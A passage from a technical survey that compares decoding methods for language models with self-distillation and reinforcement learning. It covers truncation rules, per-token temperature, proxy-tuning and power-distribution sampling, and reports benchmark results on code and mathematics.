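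In the same paper, ordinary fine-tuning left the model 4.4 points below where it started after the researchers replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones. This is compatible with Apple's gibberish run, though the two results seem to conflict. Choosing wrong answers on purpose is also a filter, and it pushes probability towards mistakes. Apple's samples were bad, but nobody had selected them for being wrong.

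For a fair comparison with a student trained on filtered samples, a decoding method would need access to the same check, so that it could keep drawing projects until one launched. Zhou and colleagues drew 512 new candidates from the model trained only on reference projects for each of the four test tasks it had failed in all 32 attempts. Between 3 and 23 candidates per task launched cleanly, so the model could already write working projects for these tasks, but only rarely. It needed 25 to 35 draws to match the chance that a single draw from the third-round student would launch.

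Changing the sampling settings might also close part of that gap without the check. All 815 candidates that failed the strict check on the training descriptions contained a parsing error, a kind of error that a lower temperature or stricter truncation often prevents. Zhou and colleagues kept the sampling settings fixed throughout, so their results don't show how many of those errors better settings could have prevented.

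## Experiments with decoding rules that adapt to context or borrow a trained component

Apple's sweep used global settings, but richer decoders can change the cut-off or temperature from one token to the next, and some rely on a trained component. They differ mainly in their inputs. Some use only the current next-token distribution, while others also use the text so far, the network's internal state or a second model's predictions.

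### Cut-offs that follow the shape of the distribution

Top-p keeps a fixed share of the probability, whatever the distribution looks like. Three newer rules set the cut-off in other ways:

- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction f of the top token's, often with f = 0.05.
- Top-nσ works on the logits and keeps every token within n standard deviations of the largest logit.
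- P-less has nothing to tune. It adds up the squares of all the probabilities and keeps every token whose probability is at least that sum.

Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, interpret the sum of squared probabilities as the chance that a randomly drawn token is correct, assuming the model's probabilities are the true ones. The sum also equals exp(−H₂), where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, so the threshold is high for a peaked distribution and low for a flat one.

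The table below applies the rules to the peaked lock (0.90, then five tokens at 0.02) and the flatter fork (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05) from the earlier example. Each entry is the number of tokens a rule keeps when temperature is applied before it. For top-nσ, the standard deviation is calculated over only the listed tokens, whereas a real decoder would use the whole vocabulary.

| Rule | Peaked, T = 1 | Flat, T = 1 | Peaked, T = 2 | Flat, T = 2 |
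|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p = 0.80 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Min-p, f = 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P-less | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At T = 2, top-p and min-p let distractors back into the peaked distribution, while the other two rules don't. Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature because temperature scales the logits and their standard deviation by the same factor.

Min-p's problem is easy to fix by raising its fraction f. After temperature T, min-p keeps a token if its original probability, before temperature, was at least f^T times the top token's. Raising f from 0.05 to √0.05, or about 0.22, therefore restores the T = 1 cut-off at T = 2. If min-p alone had truncated the training samples, one global setting could also reproduce an ideally fitted student exactly. For training temperature a and evaluation temperature b, the frozen model would need temperature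 ab and a min-p fraction of f^(1/b). Zhang and colleagues at Apple left min-p off in all their experiments.

All three rules still obey both constraints of the normal form, so they can't move a good token past a distractor.

La Rosa measured how much such rules help at the temperatures people normally use. The full study tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 grade-school arithmetic problems and 50 harder multiple-choice questions, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the multiple-choice scores of six models by 17 to 38 points: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Hermes-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3-7B. The other seven, from the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, lost at most 10 points.

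At high temperature, the share of the fragile models' outputs that ran to the token limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers didn't rise. Training after pretraining affects this fragility, since Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38, although both come from the same base model.

La Rosa then compared top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ with plain temperature sampling on ten of the models:

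| Models | Temperature | Comparisons | Largest gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six robust models | 0.7 and 1.0 | 96 | 3.3 points |
| Six robust models | 1.3 | 48 | 9.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 16 | 11.2 points |
| Hermes-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, OLMo-3-7B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 48 | 8.0 points |
| Hermes-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, OLMo-3-7B | 1.3 | 24 | 21.3 points |

On the robust models at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the rules nearly always changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. Llama-3.1-8B had already started to lose accuracy at 1.0, where min-p and top-nσ each raised it by about 11 points. On the fragile models at 1.3, every rule raised accuracy, and the best one brought it back to within 6 points of its level at 0.7.

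Truncation produced these gains by recovering accuracy lost to a high temperature. SSD's student, however, beat the frozen model at every temperature tried. Apple's frozen model also had little lost accuracy to recover, because its scores barely changed with temperature, so a better truncation rule alone probably wouldn't close an 11.8-point gap.

The evidence for that is indirect. With only 50 questions per task, La Rosa's upper confidence bound on the largest gain for robust models at 0.7 and 1.0 is 9.0 points. The study also tested each rule at one mild setting, and it did not measure coding or whether models could solve a problem when given several attempts.

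La Rosa didn't test p-less. Tan and colleagues tested it on three models at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Its accuracy stayed high while that of other rules often declined at higher temperatures, so the benefit was again protection against high temperature.

### A different temperature for each token

Changing the temperature gives a decoder more freedom than changing the cut-off. In *Hot or Cold?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the places in code where extra randomness might be useful. They ran a 2-billion-parameter code model over reference programs and ranked the tokens in each program by how badly the model predicted them. On the HumanEval benchmark, the first token of a line ranked at the 69th percentile of difficulty on average, and the first token of a code block at the 80th. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model has to choose the next control structure at these points,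 while syntax narrows the choices that follow.

Their method, AdapT, turns this into a simple rule:

1. Compute the frozen model's logits for the next token.
2. Check whether the next token opens a new code block.
3. Use a higher temperature a if it does and a lower temperature b if it doesn't.
4. Apply top-p = 0.95, draw a token and repeat.

AdapT isn't a token-level rule in the strict sense, because it looks at the text as well as the probabilities.

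The table compares AdapT with the best fixed temperature for each measure on HumanEval's 164 problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Pass@1, fixed → AdapT | Pass@5, fixed → AdapT | Pass@15, fixed → AdapT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 22.2 → 23.3 | 33.4 → 34.4 | 43.9 → 43.9 |
| InCoder-6B | 15.3 → 15.2 | 25.0 → 25.8 | 32.9 → 35.3 |
| CodeGeeX-13B | 18.0 → 18.8 | 27.7 → 29.4 | 36.0 → 40.9 |

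The largest gain, 4.9 points, amounts to eight problems. Zhu and colleagues drew exactly 15 programs per problem, so the pass@15 estimates are noisy. They also chose a and b separately for each model and benchmark. However, AdapT still beat fixed temperatures on CodeGeeX in a finer sweep, in steps of 0.1.

AdapT showed almost no benefit at pass@1. Its best temperature settings were close to zero at every token, and greedy decoding did slightly better than AdapT for two of the three models. The models are old and weak, so the result may not carry over to Qwen3, but there is no sign of a gain like SSD's 11.8 points.

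Other methods set the temperature from the entropy of the next-token distribution, on the assumption that an uncertain model should explore more. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an explicit formula:

T = T_base × (1 + τ (log H − ρ)/σ),

where H is the entropy at the current token, ρ is a chosen quantile of recent log-entropies, σ measures their spread and τ limits the adjustment. A token whose log-entropy is one unit of spread above ρ gets a temperature higher by the fraction τ. That method uses the formula to generate samples for reinforcement learning, so its results don't show what the rule does for a frozen model. *EDT* (2024) does apply entropy-based temperatures at generation time. On summarisation, choosing a temperature for every token gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than choosing one from the first token and keeping it.

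For problems with checkable answers, *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trains an adapter, a small add-on network, to choose one of four temperature-based strategies at each token while the language model stays frozen. The adapter exceeded 80% at pass@1, while a rule that used only entropy scored 72.03%, about the same as the fixed baselines.

Like an entropy rule, the adapter tended to make low-entropy tokens nearly deterministic and leave more randomness at high-entropy ones. But the eight-point difference must come from something in the context that entropy doesn't capture. This result is the best evidence that changing only the temperature of a frozen model can produce a gain nearly as large as SSD's. However, the fixed settings were fairly weak baselines, since they consisted of greedy decoding and a fixed random mixture of the four strategies, with no search for the best single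 temperature and truncation.

In *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) also train a policy to adjust a frozen model's sampling. They report relative gains of up to 88% on summarisation, but they used models of 0.5 and 2 billion parameters and did not test coding.

However cleverly a decoder sets the temperature, it can't change the order of the tokens. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) describes a decoder that can. It first samples answers from the frozen model, checks them with a verifier and fits a function S(v) that estimates the chance of eventual success after each candidate token. At uncertain or structurally important positions, it then samples in proportion to

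(p(v) e^(ηS(v)))^(1/T),

where η sets how much the estimate counts. A token in fourth place can move to first if its estimated success is high enough. The extra information comes from the verifier, however, which SSD never uses. *AdaDec* (2025) takes a different route for code: when entropy passes a learned threshold, the decoder pauses, looks ahead and reranks the candidates.

### Small heads that predict the settings

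*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoDeco, a decoder that adds two small networks, or heads, to a frozen language model. The first head predicts a temperature for the next token from the model's hidden state, the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. The second predicts a top-p from the hidden state and the predicted temperature. The heads add 1 to 2% to generation time.

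Nobody knows the right temperature for each token, so Wang and colleagues train the heads to make correct text more likely. They had models solve mathematics problems, kept selected solutions, and adjusted the heads to raise the probability of each token in them. Ordinary top-p gets in the way, because a hard cut-off gives the optimiser no slope to follow. During training they therefore multiply each token's probability by

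exp(−30 × max(0, c − P)),

where c is the cumulative probability down to that token and P the predicted top-p. A token 0.1 past the threshold keeps about 5% of its weight. The researchers also skip the loss on many tokens that the model already predicts correctly, since these would push the temperature towards zero everywhere.

AutoDeco is flexible enough to match any ideally fitted SSD student. It could fix the temperature at the product of the student's training and evaluation temperatures, and set top-p at each step to keep the student's tokens.

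Wang and colleagues tested AutoDeco on Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the model behind Apple's headline result, and on LiveCodeBench version 6:

| Model | Four mathematics tests, T = 1 → AutoDeco | LiveCodeBench, greedy | LiveCodeBench, T = 1 → AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56.05 → 56.54 | 47.75 | 48.52 → 49.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.64 → 58.13 | 69.69 | 70.15 → 71.25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.76 → 37.37 | 49.13 | 53.00 → 53.14 |
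| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.59 → 46.05 | 19.17 | 21.22 → 21.68 |

All scores are pass@1, in per cent. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gains 1.3 points on code, about a tenth of the gain from SSD over the model's recommended settings. With 128 samples per problem, this is too large to be sampling noise. The heads were trained only on mathematics, so training them on code might increase the gain.

Wang and colleagues' frozen model scored 48.5% without truncation, while Apple's never exceeded 43.5% in a sweep that apparently kept top-p at 0.8. Most of this difference must come from something other than Apple's strict truncation, such as the prompts, the output limit or the choice of problems, because greedy decoding, the strictest truncation there is, still scored 47.75% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The gap is therefore not good evidence that a looser top-p would have recovered nearly half of SSD's gain.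 For the same reason, AutoDeco's 49.8% can't be compared directly with the SSD student's 55.3%.

AutoDeco also did no better than a well-chosen global setting. Wang and colleagues used the test questions to find the best fixed temperature, in steps of 0.1, and then the best top-p at that temperature. AutoDeco scored within one point of this tuned setting on every model and benchmark. The researchers reasonably count this as a success, since a developer can't tune on the test questions and the best settings differ a lot between tasks. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the best temperature was 0.8 on one mathematics contest and 0.3 on a set of science questions.

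The heads could choose a new temperature and top-p at every token, but they gained about as much as a single good setting used for the whole benchmark. This is discouraging for the prospect of matching a trained student. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the eight-point gain in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, which was measured against greedy decoding and a fixed mixture. Those baselines are easier to beat than a search over temperature and top-p.

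*TempQuant* (2026) trains similar heads on a quantized model, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory, so that its output matches that of the full-precision version. The same approach could train heads on a frozen model to match its SSD student. Any remaining mismatch would show how far training had gone beyond changing temperature and top-p.

### Borrowing the difference between two small models

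Heads that predict sampling settings can't teach a model to prefer a different token. Proxy-tuning can, because it borrows the preferences of a smaller model that someone has already fine-tuned. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run three models on the same text and combine their logits for each token:

s(v) = s_large(v) + s_small,tuned(v) − s_small,frozen(v).

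The last two terms measure how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the token's logit in the small model. If fine-tuning raised it by 2, the decoder adds 2 to the large model's logit. It then turns the sums into probabilities as usual.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the same formula from reinforcement learning theory in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They treat the log-ratio between a tuned and an untuned model's probabilities for a whole answer as that answer's reward. Sampling whole answers exactly in proportion to their new weights is intractable, so their method, emulated fine-tuning, normalises the probabilities one token at a time. Across three model families, combining a large frozen model with a small tuned one gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small one.

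If all three models are the same size, the two frozen models cancel and the formula returns the tuned model exactly. This match would be uninformative, because the decoder would just be running the tuned model.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to long chains of reasoning. Its method, ThinkLogit, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B. Averaged over six benchmarks, ThinkLogit closed 45% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1-32B, which was trained on 1,000 examples, and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on 800,000.

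| Method, test and large model | Frozen | With borrowed logits | Tuned directly | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning, open-ended instructions, Llama 2 70B | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Proxy-tuning, arithmetic problems, Llama 2 70B | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Proxy-tuning, HumanEval pass@10, Llama 2 13B | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% |
| Proxy-tuning, HumanEval pass@10, Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
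| ThinkLogit, LiveCodeBench version 5, compared with s1.1-32B | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 60% |
| ThinkLogit, LiveCodeBench version 5, compared with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 21% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model and 88% for the 70-billion one across instruction-following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness. Proxy-tuning does best where fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds. It recovered much less of the gain in coding. At 70 billion parameters, it scored only 1.8 points higher than the small tuned model alone on HumanEval, and 3 points lower on a second coding benchmark.

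ThinkLogit did outperform both of the models it combines on code, since the small reasoning model scored 36.2% alone. Training the small model further on mathematics raised the combination's mathematics scores but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 54.1% to 52.4%, so the decoder reflects the small model's training, including what that training left out.

The two small models don't need to share the large model's vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models byte by byte, and uses a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to improve Llama-3.1-8B.

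These decoders still require training, though not of the large model itself. AutoDeco trains the heads and proxy-tuning needs a tuned small model, so neither shows what the large model could have done alone. Proxy-tuning can still save a lot of training compute because it tunes a small model instead of the large one, but it must then run the large model and both the tuned and untuned small models for every token.

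Nobody appears to have tried proxy-tuning with a small SSD student, and the algebra suggests that the result would be unusual. Suppose that the small student is trained at temperature 1.6 without truncation and fits its target perfectly. Up to a constant, its logits are then the frozen small model's divided by 1.6, and the combined logits are

s_large(v) − 0.375 s_small,frozen(v).

The large model's own ideally fitted student would instead have logits s_large(v) − 0.375 s_large(v), which only raises the temperature. Subtracting the small model's logits can reorder the tokens, favouring those that the large model scores higher than the small one does. This is contrastive decoding, an existing method that needs no fine-tuned model. Proxy-tuning could therefore change the large model in ways that SSD wouldn't, even if the small student had learned only a temperature.

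### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a decoder that adapts to context or borrows a trained component with a model fine-tuned on its own unchecked samples. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of self-distillation, but it compares its search method, which scores partial answers, only with other decoders. AutoDeco comes closest because it uses the same frozen model and benchmark as Apple's main experiment, but the baseline scores in the two papers don't match, so their results can't be compared.

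Most of the components needed for a comparison are public. Wang and colleagues say they have released AutoDeco heads for the models they evaluated, including Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Without further training, someone could run these heads, Apple's released student, and the frozen model with min-p, AdapT and the two-stage decoder, all under the same prompts and output limits. Proxy-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model with Apple's smaller instruct student would also require only sampling.

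## Experiments on reasoning: sharpening whole answers by sampling or by training

Apple's researchers altered the probabilities of one token at a time, while researchers working mainly on mathematics problems have tried sharpening whole answers. Some have compared samplers for a frozen model with a student trained towards the same target. That comparison is missing for SSD.

### The power distribution

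The power distribution gives each whole answer y the probability

π_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where p(y) is the frozen model's probability for the answer, α is a number above 1, and the sum runs over all possible answers. At α = 4, the value in most of the experiments below, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sampling at T = 1/α raises every token's probability to the same power, so it may seem to do the same thing. It doesn't, because it renormalises after every token. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). A leads to three equally likely endings and B to only one. With α = 2, the probabilities become:

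| | Token A | Each answer starting with A | The answer starting with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 23% | 31% |
| Power distribution | 43% | 14% | 57% |

The answer starting with B is the most likely of the four. The power distribution raises its probability further, but lowering the temperature reduces it, because A is more likely than B at the first step and no later step corrects for that.

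### What a token-level rule is missing

Write q_v for the frozen model's distribution over everything that could follow token v. Under the power distribution, the weight of v as the next token is

p(v)^α × Σ q_v(z)^α,

where the sum runs over all continuations z. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second measures how concentrated the continuations are. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write the difference between the two methods in terms of the Rényi entropy H_α, the same quantity that appeared in the loss for SSD. For any two tokens A and B,

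(odds of A against B under the power distribution) / (odds at T = 1/α) = exp[(1 − α)(H_α(q_A) − H_α(q_B))].

In the example, A's three endings have an entropy of log 3 and B's single ending has an entropy of zero, so the factor is 1/3. Low temperature gives A odds of 0.36 to 0.16, or 2.25. Dividing by 3 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43%.

Now suppose that in another context A also leads to a single ending. The power distribution then gives A 69%, the same as low temperature. The next-token distribution is 0.6 and 0.4 in both contexts, so a token-level rule must give A the same probability in both and be wrong in at least one. Token-level decoding is therefore much more limited here than it was for SSD. The two-stage decoder can match any ideally fitted SSD student, but no token-level rule can, in general, match a student that fits the power distribution. That student can give A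 a different probability in each context because its predictions depend on the whole context. A whole-answer procedure can too, at least in principle, by generating continuations and computing their probabilities.

### The same target from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward while penalising the student for moving away from the frozen model. Suppose the reward for an answer is just the frozen model's own log-probability for it, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence. For a student with distribution r, the objective is

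Σ r(y)[log p(y) − β log(r(y)/p(y))] = −β Σ r(y) log[r(y)/p(y)^(1 + 1/β)].

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is −β times the KL divergence from r to the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. The best student is therefore that power distribution, and a penalty of β = 1/3 corresponds to α = 4. So a sampler and a training run can have the same target distribution. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has a different target, because a checker supplies information that the frozen model's probabilities may not contain.

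Audrey Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to explain how a model can improve without outside information, an account that Tomihari and Sato build on. The frozen model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding a highly probable answer takes a search. Training does some of the search in advance and stores the result in the weights. Huang and colleagues call a trained model sharpened if, for nearly every prompt, it puts nearly all its probability on the frozen model's likeliest answer. The power distribution also concentrates on that answer as α grows. On this account, a decoder using the frozen model could match the trained model if given enough computation, and training avoids repeating the search for each answer.

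### When a likelier answer is a better one

Sharpening doesn't know which answers are correct. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α increases, the average reward on a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and log p(y) under the current power distribution. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rate is

c(1 − c)(L_right − L_wrong),

where c is the current accuracy and the two L terms are the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to that prompt. Sharpening helps as long as right answers are likelier on average than wrong ones. If B's ending is the right one in the example above, going from α = 1 to α = 2 raises accuracy from 40% to 57%. If A's three endings are the right ones, accuracy falls from 60% to 43%.

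The comparison has to be between answers to the same problem, so a model that is less confident on hard problems than on easy ones doesn't necessarily meet the condition.

Tomihari and Sato checked the condition in two ways. They first applied power sampling to a model with random weights, whose probabilities are unrelated to correctness. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, and accuracy stayed at zero. They then constructed rewards with a chosen correlation to the model's log-probability by mixing that log-probability with a number computed from a scrambled version of the text. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance, and the reward fell when the covariance was negative.

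### Sampling from the power distribution

No one can add up p(y)^α over every possible answer. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two answers' weights. Their sampler works as follows, with α = 4:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens from the frozen model at T = 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and regenerate everything after it, up to the end of the current block.
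3. Keep the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α g(x)] / [p(x)^α g(x′)]}, where g is the chance of generating that version's replaced stretch at T = 0.25.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then generate the next block.

The g terms correct for the proposals' bias towards some texts over others. With enough repetitions, the procedure would draw exactly from the power distribution.

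Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which rewarded correct answers to training problems from the MATH dataset. MATH500 contains 500 test problems from the same dataset. All scores are pass@1 percentages.

| Model and test | Frozen | Frozen, T = 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
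| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models, without using any correct answers. It did better than GRPO on code, but GRPO had trained only on mathematics, so the coding scores are weak evidence of how the sampler would compare with reinforcement learning on code. Phi's GRPO run barely improved its mathematics and made its coding worse, so it is a weak baseline.

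The third column is more relevant to what decoding can do with little compute. In all six rows, lowering the temperature gave between 62% and 77% of power sampling's gain over the frozen model, with no extra compute. Power sampling, which sharpens whole answers, added another 3 to 15 points.

Power sampling also kept its answers varied. With several attempts per problem, it solved more of MATH500 than the GRPO model did, and with many attempts it did about as well as the frozen model.

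Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for an answer of 679 tokens, the average on MATH500. But their formula is an approximation for long answers. Counting block by block for the four blocks of such an answer, including the first drafts, gives about 14 times as many.

### A faster sampler

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates the missing second factor, Σ q_v(z)^α. This sum equals the average of q_v(z)^(α − 1) over continuations drawn from the frozen model. The sampler takes the eight most likely candidates for the next step, generates eight continuations of each, and averages q_v(z)^(α − 1) over each candidate's continuations. It multiplies each average by the candidate's own p^α and draws one candidate in proportion to the results. To save time, it works on blocks of tokens and can stop each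 continuation early.

Dividing one noisy estimate by another introduces a bias that shrinks as 1/M for M continuations. Ji and colleagues reduce it with the jackknife, a standard correction that recombines estimates that each leave out one continuation, so the bias shrinks as 1/M². Without it, accuracy dropped by an average of 4.29%.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the new sampler scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's sampler. A simpler method, generating 16 whole answers and returning the most common final result, scored 78.9%, slightly above the GRPO model's 78.5%.

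Ji and colleagues also use a toy problem to illustrate why looking ahead might help reasoning. A model chooses between planning (probability 0.4) and guessing (0.6). Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so the frozen model is right 71% of the time. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling mostly picks guessing and raises the success rate only to 74%, while the power distribution raises it to 86%. The example slightly overstates the power distribution's advantage, because greedy decoding would choose guessing and still be right every time.

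Both samplers target the power distribution, so they should get similar coding scores if they reach it. But on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, the faster sampler scored 75.6% and Karan and Du's scored 62.2%. With Qwen2.5-32B, the scores were 79.3% and 56.7%. A gap of about 23 points on 164 problems is far too large to be noise, so at least one of the samplers must be far from the power distribution.

### Picking the likeliest answer does much of the work

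Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) report in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of the practical samplers reaches its target distribution. They ran Karan and Du's procedure for 400 steps and compared it with a greedy search that ignores the g terms. As α increased, the sampler behaved more like the greedy search, accepting new text when it was more probable than the current text and then getting stuck.

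An experiment by Tomihari and Sato supports this. They changed the acceptance rule so that the sampler kept a new version only if it was more likely than the old one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.8% on MATH500 with this hill-climbing rule and 71.4% with the proper rule at α = 4.

Talwar and colleagues make a similar argument about the faster sampler. The probabilities of long continuations differ by enormous factors, so the most likely of the eight dominates the average, and the sampler effectively picks the candidate with the most likely continuation, whatever the value of α. This can't be a complete explanation, since Ji and colleagues found that accuracy was best at α = 4 or 5 and worse at 8. But α also controls the candidate's own factor, p^α, which could explain why accuracy depends on α.

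A third sampler, Power-SMC, extends many partial answers in parallel and periodically duplicates those with high weights. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial answers, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that they were equivalent to only about eight independent samples. The 64 final answers had only six distinct beginnings.

If these samplers work by finding likely text, simpler searches should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried likelihood-based best-of-N, which draws several answers at T = 0.25 and returns the one that is most likely under the frozen model. They also tried a version that selects during generation. It extends 16 answers at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. The last row of the table is for a trained model, discussed below.

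| Method, MATH500 pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, T = 1 | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Frozen, T = 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Selection during generation | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Trained towards the power distribution | Collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

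Selection during generation recovered 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. Ordinary best-of-N with the per-token average recovered all of that gain for one model and about half for the other two.

These gains did not carry over to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Power-SMC gained at most 0.7 points over low temperature on it, and all three models did worse with selection during generation than with low temperature alone. On these questions, answers with higher probability are apparently not much more accurate.

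### Training a student on the sampler's answers

Tomihari and Sato turned power sampling into a form of self-distillation. They used Karan and Du's sampler to draw answers from a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH training problems, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers without checking them. In principle, this differs from SSD only in how the samples are drawn, although the training was lighter because it adjusted only a small set of added weights for three passes over the data. They tested every combination on MATH500, drawing four answers per problem. The last column gives the score when they kept the answer with the highest average log-probability under the frozen model.

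| Model and sampling | One answer | Likeliest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, T = 1 | 50.8 | 68.0 |
| Frozen, T = 0.25 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Frozen, power sampling | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| Student, T = 1 | 64.3 | 76.4 |
| Student, T = 0.25 | 72.2 | 76.8 |

If the student had matched the distribution of the sampler that produced its training answers, it would also have scored 71.4% at T = 1. The student actually scored 64.3%, lower than the frozen model at low temperature. Training on 500 answers therefore transferred only part of the sharpening. The student overtook the sampler only when sampled at T = 0.25, which sharpened its distribution a second time.

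Sampling the frozen model at low temperature recovers 82% of that best student's gain, and power sampling recovers 96%. The student still beats low temperature by 3.9 points, which is more than the variation between runs. But Tomihari and Sato tried only one low temperature on the frozen model, 0.25. Since sharpening twice helped the student, the frozen model might also have done better at a lower temperature or with greedy decoding.

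The last column shows results from drawing four whole answers at low temperature and keeping the most likely one. The frozen model scored 75.6% this way, more than the student scored with one answer, and used less than a third of the compute of power sampling. The student scored 76.8% with the same procedure, but the difference is six problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. In this experiment, then, a decoder can reproduce nearly all of the student's pass@1, and training mainly helps the model give a good answer on the first draw. Generating the training answers took more than a day on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning took less than an hour.

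The pattern was similar on code. After training on power samples for simple programming problems, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B student scored 41.6% on HumanEval at T = 1 and 54.1% at T = 0.25, while power sampling scored 53.8%. Tomihari and Sato give no low-temperature score for the frozen model, but Karan and Du measured 51.2% for the same model, and the two papers' T = 1 scores agree to within a point. This suggests that training added about 3 points beyond lowering the temperature alone. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH500, the student scored 47.0%, well below power sampling's 51.3%.

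Tomihari and Sato also ran GRPO with the model's own log-probability as the reward. They set β = 0.33, which should lead to α = 4 at the optimum, but training stopped far from that optimum, and the trained model scored 49.9% at T = 1, no better than the frozen model. At T = 0.25, it scored 69.9%.

### Reinforcement learning towards the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues studied what happens when a model gets much closer to the target. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. The model generates new answers throughout training, and the algorithm scores each one by how far its probability under the current model exceeds its probability under the power distribution. It then compares each score with the average for the other answers in the group and shifts probability accordingly.

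They always sampled the model at T = 1/α, both during and after training. Before training, sampling from the model was therefore the same as low-temperature decoding, and training only had to learn the factor that depends on the continuations. Low temperature leaves this factor out, so any change in score comes from adding it. This is the cleanest comparison available between token-level and whole-answer sharpening. They also trained much more heavily than Tomihari and Sato, using 800 steps with 320 new answers per step while α rose from 1.5 to 4.

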